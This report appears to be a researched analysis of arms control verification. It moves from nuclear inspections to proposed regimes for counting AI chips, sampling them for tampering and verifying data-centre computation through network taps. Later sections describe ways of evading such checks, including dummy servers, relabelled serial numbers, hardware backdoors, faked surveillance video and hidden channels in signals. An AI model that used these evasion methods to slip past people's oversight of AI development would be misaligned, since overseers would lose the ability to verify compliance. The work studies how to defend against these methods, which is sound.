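The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year arose because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, as War on the Rocks explains. Someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to check. The treaty signed that year avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. A later American-Soviet treaty, which came into force in 1990, did include on-site inspections. It capped the size of underground explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals.

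The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, including those underground. It has never entered into force, because a long list of named countries must all ratify it first and several have not. But the treaty required its organisation to have a monitoring network ready for the day it took effect, and countries could host sensors before then. The network, planned at about 300 stations, monitors the ground, sea and air for shock waves and samples the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

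Once in force, the treaty would also allow inspectors to visit the site of a suspected test if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed. Until then, states have no general right of inspection, although they are much better at detecting tests seismically than they were in 1963. Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports that in November 2026, at the 67th session of the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, Iran's ambassador criticised President Trump for advocating a return to nuclear testing.

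### How much the clean record proves

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each type: comprehensive safeguards together with the Additional Protocol; the inspections under INF, START I and New START; and the test-ban sensor network. Their weaker predecessors failed. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards alone, and the IAEA's routine checks did not reveal them.

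The older safeguards did better at the task they were designed for. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. In North Korea, the agency's first inspections showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but they did not stop it from leaving the NPT and building a bomb.

A record with no failures is weak evidence that a system works if few states have tried to cheat. A system that catches only half of all attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. Baker finds no more than a few known serious attempts against any of the strongest systems. He knows of no country that tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear fuel or bomb material while it was applying the Additional Protocol. Neither the United States nor Russia is widely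 thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. North Korea's six nuclear tests are a larger sample, but North Korea announced them, so they don't show how well the monitoring network would detect a small test that a state had tried to muffle.

The count may also leave out successful cheating, since a violation that nobody discovers does not appear in the record. The claim that "every known attempt was detected" is therefore partly true by definition. Baker replies that states usually want others to know they have the bomb, for deterrence and prestige, and that a change of government often brings old programmes to light. This is fairly persuasive about countries acquiring their first weapons, though Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. It is less persuasive about a nuclear power that keeps extra warheads, because it already has its deterrent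 and would gain nothing by admitting to them. Experts also still disagree about whether the signs of a nuclear explosion in 1979, now called the Vela incident, came from a test by a member of the 1963 treaty.

The Additional Protocol's record is also short. Comprehensive safeguards had been in use for about twenty years before Iraq's programme exposed their main weakness, and many protocols have been in force for little longer than that. Adoption is voluntary, so a government planning a secret programme can decline, and the clean record may partly reflect which countries chose to join.

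The one serious trial of the Protocol so far was in Iran, with mixed results. While Iran was applying the Protocol, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which other governments had pointed out, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. Iran could not explain them convincingly. The IAEA had discovered undeclared activities, but it depended on tips to do so, and the dispute that followed lasted years.

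There has been only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the missile treaties. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States said that Russia had developed and flight-tested a banned missile. Baker tentatively counts this as a success for monitoring, mainly for national technical means. It is unclear how long Russia had been violating the treaty before the United States knew.

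### Gaps that stayed open

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union ran a secret programme after joining and that defectors exposed it. This failure was on the scale of Iraq's, but it did not lead to a stronger system. Negotiators drafted a protocol with inspections, but the attempt collapsed in 2001. War on the Rocks attributes the collapse partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence research and export controls, and partly to the difficulty of telling a weapons plant from an ordinary biotechnology company. As of August 2026, the convention still had no standing verification system.

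After 1991 the IAEA already had inspectors, legal agreements with each state and a board that could act when problems were found. The Biological Weapons Convention had none of these, so its members would have had to create an inspection system from nothing, and any of the major powers could block it.

A strong inspection power may also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of another. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. As far as is publicly known, no member has requested one. When Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, the inspectorate relied on fact-finding missions instead, and the other members suspended some of Syria's rights. The IAEA's special inspections had a similar history. When Israel bombed a building in Syria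 that press reports described as a nuclear reactor, the agency did not carry out a special inspection, and took several years to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor. Both kinds of inspection begin with one party openly voicing suspicion of another, which governments seem reluctant to do even when the evidence is strong.

### Strong systems that ended

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score depends on factors such as how many methods an agreement uses, how much inspectors may see and whether a state can delay or refuse a visit. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so small differences in score mean little, but large ones are instructive when compared with what has since happened to the agreements.

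| Agreement | Verification score | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 59 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 57 | Expired in February 2026, no successor |
| INF Treaty | 54 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 49 | Defunct |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 | In force |

The four highest-scoring agreements have all ended, and three of the weakest are still in force. Factors other than strict verification may explain this. Most of the strong agreements were between two rivals, covered weapons that both sides valued highly, and had fixed terms, whereas states lose little by remaining in a treaty that nobody checks. But an agreement can evidently lose a high standard of inspection after reaching it.

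New START ended gradually. The two sides paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia formally stopped them. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, and the following month Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance by visiting its bases. The treaty expired three years later. For the first time in decades, the two largest nuclear arsenals have no formal monitoring system.

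A separate count suggests this is part of a wider decline. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, reviewed 128 agreements and found 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. They attribute the earlier success to a period when rivals felt vulnerable and trusted each other enough to act on it. Both analyses came out of a two-day research workshop, and neither tests its political explanation against others. The explanation does fit what happened to New START, whose inspection procedures had worked for years before relations between the two governments broke down.

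### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran once accepted some of the most intensive monitoring of any country. Under the 2015 deal, it applied the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor its mines and centrifuge workshops. It also needed UN Security Council approval for many nuclear-related purchases abroad. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually reduced its compliance and later stopped applying the Protocol.

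On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because Iran had never explained the uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency says Iran had failed to cooperate on that question since 2019, so the finding took about six years. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report, describes what followed. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although the agency maintains that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged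 sites, according to the director general's statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). The board then passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. A new war began on 28 February 2026.

The board voted on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The last such report, in 2006, led to binding demands and then several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against, and since both can veto any council action, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) predicts that nothing will come of the report. Less than two weeks later, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

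In the autumn, Iran let inspectors visit only the Bushehr power plant. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out a diversion of declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). This is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. Before the 2025 attacks Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all of it is. That amount would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, by the IAEA measure cited in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

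At the end of November, Iran held that the agency could not demand access to bombed sites until the agency condemned the bombing. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026) reports that Iran also accuses the IAEA's director general of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, and says that wartime inspections would help its enemies plan more attacks. The accusation may be false, but Iran's fear matches the one in Coe and Vaynman's model, because an inspection that shows whether Iran is complying would also show what the bombs missed.

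The IAEA already has the right to inspect the sites, so more legal authority would not solve this problem. The agency depends on the Security Council to penalize refusal, and the council's permanent members disagree. Deterrence requires that *p* × *L* > *G*, but the agency's chance of detection, *p*, has fallen sharply while the penalty for being caught, *L*, has become uncertain.

### What negotiators can arrange in advance

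A power that the inspectorate does not yet need is the easiest thing to plan. When the IAEA's founders were drafting its statute in 1956, the United States persuaded Thailand to propose a clause letting a state invite safeguards on its own plants. Fischer and most of his colleagues thought the clause naive because they believed no sane government would use it. The IAEA's inspections in NPT states now rest on that clause. Environmental sampling after 1991 is another example. The fate of special and challenge inspections suggests that such powers should be part of ordinary practice, so that using one does not imply an accusation.

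Negotiators can also decide which changes will need ratification. Baker notes that the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, but widening the scope of inspections required approval from national legislatures. That took years longer, and the wider scope still does not apply everywhere. Some negotiators of the 1971 agreement worried, though, that a future majority might use flexibility to weaken inspections. Governments may also resist discretion once it applies to them, as the industrial states' reaction to the rules of the 1960s shows.

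States can gain early experience with mild inspections only if someone sets up an inspectorate to carry them out. According to one history that Baker quotes, most states would not have accepted ambitious safeguards until they had seen the first ones at work. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention never had that experience.

It would be reckless to rely on a visible failure to prompt stronger inspections, because nobody can control when one will happen. It was partly luck that Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered before it had produced a bomb, and six more years passed before the Additional Protocol was ready for signature. Parties could shorten that delay by drafting stricter rules in advance and agreeing on what kind of discovery would bring them into force.

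Treaty drafters also cannot control whether the parties stay on good terms, but some forms of monitoring depend on good relations less than others. Russia ended New START's inspections by refusing to admit the inspectors. The test-ban sensors have kept working through the same years, even though the test-ban treaty is not in force, because most of them can detect an explosion in a country that has stopped cooperating.

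## Counting and examining AI chips: procedure and estimated cost

AI chips are harder to detect from a distance than nuclear explosions, so inspectors need owners to let them in. Manufacturers are developing remote checks of a chip's location, but these work only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. In the appendices to his 2023 study, Baker set out how inspectors could keep track of the world's AI chips, mostly with methods adapted from nuclear inspections. He meant to show that a reliable system was possible, and did not recommend this one.

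His imagined treaty would require states to report every advanced AI chip and its location, as well as the machines that make such chips. Each chip would need certain design features, including a unique identifier. States could keep data-centre chips only in production plants, data centres, and storage or disposal sites, with a time limit on transit between them.

### The register

Inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a list of the chips that belong there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a central register that records each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and transfers, starting at the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) would add a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible if a chip disappears, so every company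 has a reason to be careful about whom it sells to. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough to expose diversion, since a frontier training run needs so many chips.

New chips are the easier ones to count because fewer than 20 plants make them, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They consider a register highly feasible and estimate that it would take less than a year to set up, given strong political support. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is slightly more cautious. He thinks a register still needs engineering work, but no fundamental research, and rates physical inspection as ready to use now.

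Millions of chips were already in use before anyone proposed to register them, and checks that start from the register will miss any chip whose owner never registers it. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, 4.5 million remain untraced. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for.

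Incomplete records can still be useful. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that an inspector may know only roughly how many chips a company has bought. If the building that is supposed to house the chips is too small to hold that many, the inspector has good grounds to investigate.

### A visit, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald wrote their guide for officials enforcing American export controls, but much of it would also suit a treaty. Combined with Baker's procedure, it gives roughly this sequence.

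1. **Documents.** The owner sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors.
2. **Random list.** The inspectors draw identifiers at random from the chips registered at the site. They give short notice of the visit, so that the owner has little time to prepare a deception.
3. **Examination.** The owner takes the inspectors to each chip on the list. They check its identifier, confirm that it works and look for tampering.
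4. **Search for unlisted chips.** The inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and look some of them up in the register. They also search rooms that supposedly contain no chips, while colleagues watch the exits and check whatever leaves.
5. **Comparison with the plans.** The inspectors compare the building with its declared layout to find hidden rooms. Nuclear inspectors do the same at plants that handle uranium or plutonium.
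6. **Report.** They photograph the equipment, record any discrepancies and ask the owner to explain them.

The examination and the search each catch a kind of cheating that the other misses. The examination starts from the list, so it can reveal that a listed chip is missing, while the search starts from the racks and can reveal chips that are not on the list.

An owner might claim that any chip the inspectors ask for has recently left the site. To address this, Baker proposes requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after receiving it. The IAEA uses a similar rule for nuclear material. An owner could also report chips as destroyed but keep them. Inspectors could watch the destruction, or the treaty could require owners to store old chips until they are obsolete.

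Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera within view of another, so that the second records any interference with the first. Each camera would also hold a cryptographic credential that shows which device the pictures came from. Avellar and Grunewald worry that a cheat could generate fake video in real time. To make the cheat fool two systems at once, they suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement across a boundary.

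If a visit is too expensive, an inspector can direct the owner's staff around the building by video and ask them to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald also propose giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy or trade office, which would check and return them. The deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country first. Staff at the embassy or trade office would still have to recognise a replica.

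### Dummy servers and hidden changes

US prosecutors have described an alleged attempt to defeat this kind of check. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises a March 2026 indictment, which alleges that three men diverted servers containing restricted chips to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors to find in place of the real servers. Before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, one of the men and a broker allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on boxes and dummies. The defendants are presumed innocent.

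Inspectors who only read labels could fall for such a trick. Avellar and Grunewald advise them to check that the equipment works and to examine the stickers. A stronger check would first screen chips by serial number and then test a chip's identity while it is switched on. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that can sign messages, and a replica without the key cannot produce the signature. Anyone who extracted a key could make another device pass for the genuine chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a capable state.

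A genuine chip can also be altered. Ansari argues that a state could edit the circuits of individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but that doing so to thousands would be economically implausible. He is more worried about a backdoor, a hidden weakness added during design, manufacture or packaging that then appears in a whole production run. He thinks it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors could find later, which is the standard the IAEA works to, and that chips don't need to be tamper-proof.

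Checking for a backdoor requires looking inside the chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that X-ray imaging could in theory check every chip without damaging it, but so far it either requires a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, or shows too little detail. Electron microscopes can reveal the finest structures but destroy the chip, so they suit small random samples. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) likewise reserves imaging for small sets of suspect devices. Electrical measurements, such as how much power a chip draws, are faster and need not damage the chip, so they are more practical for checking large numbers of chips.

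The number of chips inspectors would have to destroy depends on how many carry the backdoor. If half of a production run does, a random sample of four chips has a 94% chance of including one. If only 10,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips do, inspectors would have to destroy about 4,650 for a 90% chance of including one. At an illustrative $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $140 million, not including laboratory work.

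Even a perfect image of a chip has to be checked against the design its maker has supplied, and Baker and colleagues list how to do this as an unsolved problem. A flaw planted in the silicon's impurities, as described earlier, might not show in the image at all. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* does not rely on such examinations, and treats any processor that a side did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection. Seals help in this design, but guards, cameras or sensors have to watch the verification equipment the whole time. This is a much heavier commitment than an annual visit. The design requires it because, in the paper's view, hardware on which a determined state cannot hide its tampering is unlikely to be made soon.

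### How many layers of detection

Baker counts at least five layers of detection against a serious attempt to use many chips at undeclared sites. At least two cover each route by which chips could reach those sites. For example, instruments on a factory's machines, records of the materials it bought and checks at its gates could all reveal that it had under-reported its output. At least two more layers, such as satellite pictures and inspections of suspected locations, cover the hidden site itself. The last layer is people who know about the scheme and might reveal it.

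He counts three layers of detection against tampering with chips at declared sites: examinations of random samples, video surveillance, and, again, people who know about it. He thinks some of the layers, alone or combined, could provide at least a 90% chance of detection. He bases this judgement on how similar methods have performed in nuclear arms control, and no one has tested the whole system on chips.

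The layers probably provide less protection than their number suggests. Several depend on the same register, so a false entry at the factory could mislead both gate monitors and data-centre inspectors. Inspections of suspected sites count as a layer, but governments may be as reluctant to request them as they have been under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Cameras would show someone opening a server, but not a backdoor already in the chip when it arrived.

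According to Ansari, current practice is far from a full system of this kind. He cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scheme for auditing AI, whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Inspectors could start counting chips now, but could not yet rule out hidden weaknesses in them.

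### How many chips to examine

Nobody could examine every chip every year, so inspectors would rely on samples. Baker adapts a formula from Shavit for the number they need:

*n* = *F* × log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*)

- *n* is the number of chips that inspectors examine in a year.
- *F* is the number of times a year that they draw a fresh sample.
- *p* is the chance of detection that they want from each sample.
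- *M* is the number of chips that a serious violation would involve.
- *N* is the total number of chips from which they draw.

If *M* of the *N* chips are bad, one random draw misses them with a chance of 1 − *M*/*N*, and a sample of *k* chips misses them all with a chance of (1 − *M*/*N*) raised to the power *k*. Setting this equal to 1 − *p*, the chance of failure that inspectors will accept, and solving for *k* gives the size of one sample. Multiplying by *F* gives the total for the year. The formula assumes that inspectors can draw the same chip twice, so its answer is slightly too high.

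Suppose an owner has tampered with 10,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site. A randomly chosen chip has a 90% chance of being intact, and the chance that 22 are all intact is about 10%. Inspectors who examine 22 randomly chosen chips therefore have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with.

Baker applied the formula to a deliberately extreme case, with 2.5 billion chips in the world. He assumed that a violation would require between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year, and that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of detecting it from one sample a year. With *M* = 10,000, *M*/*N* is 0.000004 and the sample size *n* is about 580,000 chips. With *M* = 100,000, *n* is about 58,000.

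For the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the same calculation gives about 4,650 examinations for a violation involving 10,000 chips, and 464 for one involving 100,000.

| Chips in a violation (*M*) | Examinations a year, 2.5 billion chips | Examinations a year, 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58,000 | 464 |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | 4,650 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 million | 46,500 |
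| 100 | 58 million | 465,000 |

The chip count is an estimate. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. An error of that size could change the number of examinations from 4,650 to as few as 3,100 or as many as 7,000.

The stock is also growing quickly. A New York Times article from July 2026, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, puts it at about 20 million AI chips and projects that it will double roughly every nine months. At that rate the stock would reach 200 million around the start of 2029 and Baker's extreme case in late 2031. Reaching those numbers will probably take longer, because growth in computing power comes partly from better chips rather than more of them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters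 of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

As chips improve, inspectors should also account for each chip's computing power. Broadcom's 800,000 chips in that quarter were equivalent to about 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, so 4,000 of them could do the work of 10,000 H100s. An owner planning a violation would prefer to use its most powerful chips. Inspectors can therefore make a chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing power. The formula then still works if *M* and *N* are both measured in H100-equivalents.

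Because *n* rises in proportion to *N*, the country with the most chips would face the most examinations. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. To have the same chance of detecting a violation of the same size in each country, inspectors would have to examine about seven times as many chips in the United States as in China. This difference might be hard to explain to Congress, even though both countries would be held to the same standard.

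Catching violations shorter than a year need not require sampling many more chips. Suppose a forbidden job needs 10,000 chips for a year, and an owner finishes it in a month by using 120,000. Inspectors would need to sample monthly, because a yearly sample could miss the job. But each monthly sample could be about a twelfth of the size, because twelve times as many chips would be running the job, so the total for the year would stay at about 4,640 chips.

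### What a clean sample proves

Inspectors will usually find no bad chips. If they examine *n* randomly chosen chips and all are clean, they can be 95% confident that the share of bad chips is no more than about 3/*n*. This rule follows from the formula for a single sample with *p* set to 0.95, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

After 300 clean examinations, then, the bad share is at most about 1%. At a site with 100,000 chips, that still leaves room for 1,000 bad ones. A worldwide sample of 4,650 clean chips would leave room for about 13,000 among 20.2 million. (This is higher than the 10,000 in the table because the table uses 90% confidence.)

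Both calculations assume that inspectors always recognise a bad chip when they examine it. If they recognise it only half the time, they need about twice as many examinations. More examinations don't help if the method can never detect a particular backdoor. A clean sample also provides no evidence about chips missing from the register. A million unregistered chips would be a hundred times the number needed for Baker's smaller violation.

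### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker used these numbers to ask whether inspecting chips would burden states more than the IAEA's work does. He made three rough comparisons and treated a burden up to ten times the IAEA's as roughly similar.

He began by comparing the number of inspections needed with the number the IAEA carried out, about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, only some of which would have held advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had located 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Monthly visits to all of them would come to 1,032 a year, still well below the IAEA's total.

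Baker then compared the number of chips that inspectors would examine with the number of items that the IAEA examined, relative to the size of the world economy. The IAEA checked 25,000 seals in each of those years. He estimated that it also examined 140,000 items a year during stocktakes, assuming that inspectors visited 80% of 700 facilities and looked at 250 items in each. His extreme case of 580,000 chips is about three and a half times the IAEA's total of 165,000. The 4,650 examinations for today's stock would be less than 3% of that total.

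Baker argued that this burden would not grow faster than the economy, because only a much richer world could make so many chips. Even at an assumed $1,000 each, 2.5 billion chips would cost $2.5 trillion, about as much as the world then spent on research and development. Epoch AI now says AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, which would make the total at least ten times higher.

The third comparison was lost production. Sales of nuclear energy make up about 0.4% of world output. If inspections stop an average plant for two days a year, the lost production is about 0.002% of world output. For chips, Baker assumed that examining one would put 100 out of use for a day, and that AI chips produced all world output. If a violation involves 10,000 chips, inspectors examine 0.023% of all chips a year, however many exist. The loss is then 0.023% × 100/365, or about 0.006% of world output,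 three times the nuclear figure.

This estimate is very cautious because it assumes that AI chips produce all of world output. Inspection would take up 0.006% of the working time of a data-centre owner's chips, compared with two days, or about 0.5% of the year, for a nuclear plant. Data centres also remove chips for their own reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, data centres worldwide would replace about 91,000 chips a year, or almost twenty for every examination. The rate is uncertain because the study covered only a few replacements, but inspectors would clearly add little to the number of chips removed.

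The figure of 100 idle chips may be too low during a large training run, because thousands of chips work on one job and removing one may interrupt them all. If every examination idled 10,000 chips for a day, the chips would lose about 0.6% of their working time, similar to the loss at a nuclear plant. Owners could avoid much of this loss by scheduling examinations during maintenance, but that would give advance warning of the examinations.

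### Where the estimate could fail

The estimate depends most on the size of a violation. Baker assumed a violation would use 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, at a time when a leading model, PaLM, had used about 6,000 chips for two months. But by Shavit's figure, given earlier, about 80 H100s running at full theoretical speed could do PaLM's training computation in a year. To detect a violation of that size among 20.2 million chips, inspectors would need about 580,000 examinations a year, as many as in Baker's extreme case.

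Of the eight treaty proposals and studies that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include a limit on the computation in a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so 10²⁷ operations would take about 32,000 H100s running for a year, and 10²⁴ would take 32. Checking the higher limit would require about 1,450 examinations a year, and checking the lower one about 1.45 million, or 7% of all chips. By Baker's method, checking the lower limit would take up about 2% of the chips' working time. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed and so need more chips, which would make them somewhat easier to find. Even so, a strict treaty would be far more expensive to check by sampling than a lenient one.

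Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, in different places, might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may also have to monitor fairly small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about enough for 100 H100s. Most presumably hold few AI chips or none, but visiting each one once a year to make sure would take three to ten times as many inspections as the IAEA carries out.

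Inspectors could not save much by visiting only some of the sites. If all the bad chips are in one building and inspectors visit a random half of the buildings, the chance of detection is at most 50%, however many chips they examine in each. The formula also assumes that every chip on the list is equally likely to be selected, so inspectors have to go wherever the selected chips are.

Baker also assumed that inspectors could measure a chip factory's output without interrupting production, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of its machines. He warned that costs could be much higher if they couldn't. There are so few of these factories that stopping even one would affect customers around the world. Inspecting the machines themselves might disrupt production more and would expose some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

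### The price of the equipment

All three comparisons concern visits and leave out the cost of making chips checkable. Baker's plan needs special features in the chips, which someone has to design and manufacture and which may slow the chips down. He thought further research and a narrow treaty could in theory keep the total cost close to that of nuclear inspections, but he did not estimate how much the chip features would add.

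*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a cost target for equipment that owners could add to existing data centres, mainly to record what the chips are doing. The target is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, based on the paper's prediction that political and commercial acceptance will depend on staying below those levels. These figures are a guess about what owners would tolerate, not an estimate of what the equipment will cost, which nobody can know until someone has built it at scale.

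The chips at stake are worth far more than Baker's inspections would cost. At the illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, the world's 20.2 million chips are worth about $600 billion, so 1% of them are worth $6 billion and 10% are worth $60 billion. If each examination cost as much as $10,000, including travel, 4,650 examinations a year would cost about $47 million. For a treaty that concerns only large violations, sending inspectors is cheap, and whether the total price is acceptable depends almost entirely on the cost of equipment and guards.

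The 1% target also gives large sites much more to spend on verification. A data centre with 100,000 chips at that price could spend $30 million, while one with 100 chips could spend $30,000, which would not pay for a round-the-clock guard for a year. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of monitored data centres and letting the chips' owners keep the right to use them remotely. That would spread the cost of guards and cameras over more chips and leave inspectors with fewer buildings to search.

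## Recording a data centre's network traffic and recomputing samples of its work

Inspectors who have counted the chips in a data centre still do not know what those chips compute. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a detailed plan to find out by continuously recording the data centre's network traffic and later recomputing a small random sample of its work. Naci Cankaya wrote the paper in 2026 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya published it as a working draft to attract criticism, and nobody has built the whole system.

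### One request, from question to verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question. The chatbot's model runs on a few hundred chips, which can communicate with the outside world only over cables that have network taps. Four steps go on all the time, for all traffic:

1. The question comes in over a cable, and the answer goes back the same way as a stream of tokens, the words and parts of words that language models work with. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable.
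2. The tap divides the traffic into groups of network packets and computes a hash of each group. It cannot tell where one answer ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes travel over an optical fibre that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same signal. Both store the hashes and note when they arrived.
4. The prover keeps the traffic itself. It recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else, and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.

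The remaining steps may come much later, and only for a sample:

5. The verifier chooses hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a closed facility on the prover's site.
6. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the model's weights and a record of how the chips ran the job.
7. Computers in the facility confirm that the traffic matches the hashes. They piece together the question and answer, run the model again and compare the results.
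8. They check whether the agreement allowed the job, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.
9. If the computers agree with one another, the facility releases an answer in a form fixed beforehand. When all is well, this can consist of nothing more than the hashes the verifier asked about.

The verifier never receives the question, the answer or the weights. The network taps are very simple, which leaves an attacker little to exploit, and the complicated processing happens in the closed facility. The prover has to keep its records, so the verifier can recheck old ones with newer software, and a prover that cheats risks being caught by checks developed later.

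Much of the traffic on these cables comes from tasks other than answering questions, such as engineers logging in to fix machines and servers loading files. Ideally, the prover could account for all outgoing traffic by pointing to incoming traffic, but Cankaya lists as an open question how far a working data centre can do this.

The two sides also have to agree on how much traffic goes into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets to a hash and one token to a packet. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the prover has to produce both answers to account for it. Smaller groups would reduce the recomputation needed for each check, but a hash of a single token would reveal the token, because a language model has only about 200,000 tokens to choose from and the verifier could hash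 them all in advance. The same paper estimates that one specialised chip could guess any ordinary sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this guessing.

### How the design avoids a shared trusted chip

Rival states have never managed to build complex electronics that both would trust. In the MIRI design, each side therefore relies on its own computers, and the two share only optical components with no electronics.

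The most important device is the passive splitter. In its simplest form, it is glass fibres fused together so that light from one continues into two, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. One-way links can be almost as simple, with a laser at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end. The prover can also put splitters on the link to confirm that nothing travels backwards.

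Splitters let each side check the other's equipment. The tap belongs to the verifier but handles the prover's secrets, so the prover takes a copy of everything the tap sends and compares it with its own hashes. The tap might still hide information in the timing or physical properties of the light. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the signal into ordinary bits and sends them out again with new timing. The prover could change the hashes at this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device.

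Cankaya and colleagues use a similar exchange to produce the random numbers their equipment uses to overwrite parts of a packet that could carry hidden messages. Each side's device commits to a number before either reveals its own. The devices then combine the two numbers, so neither side can control the result.

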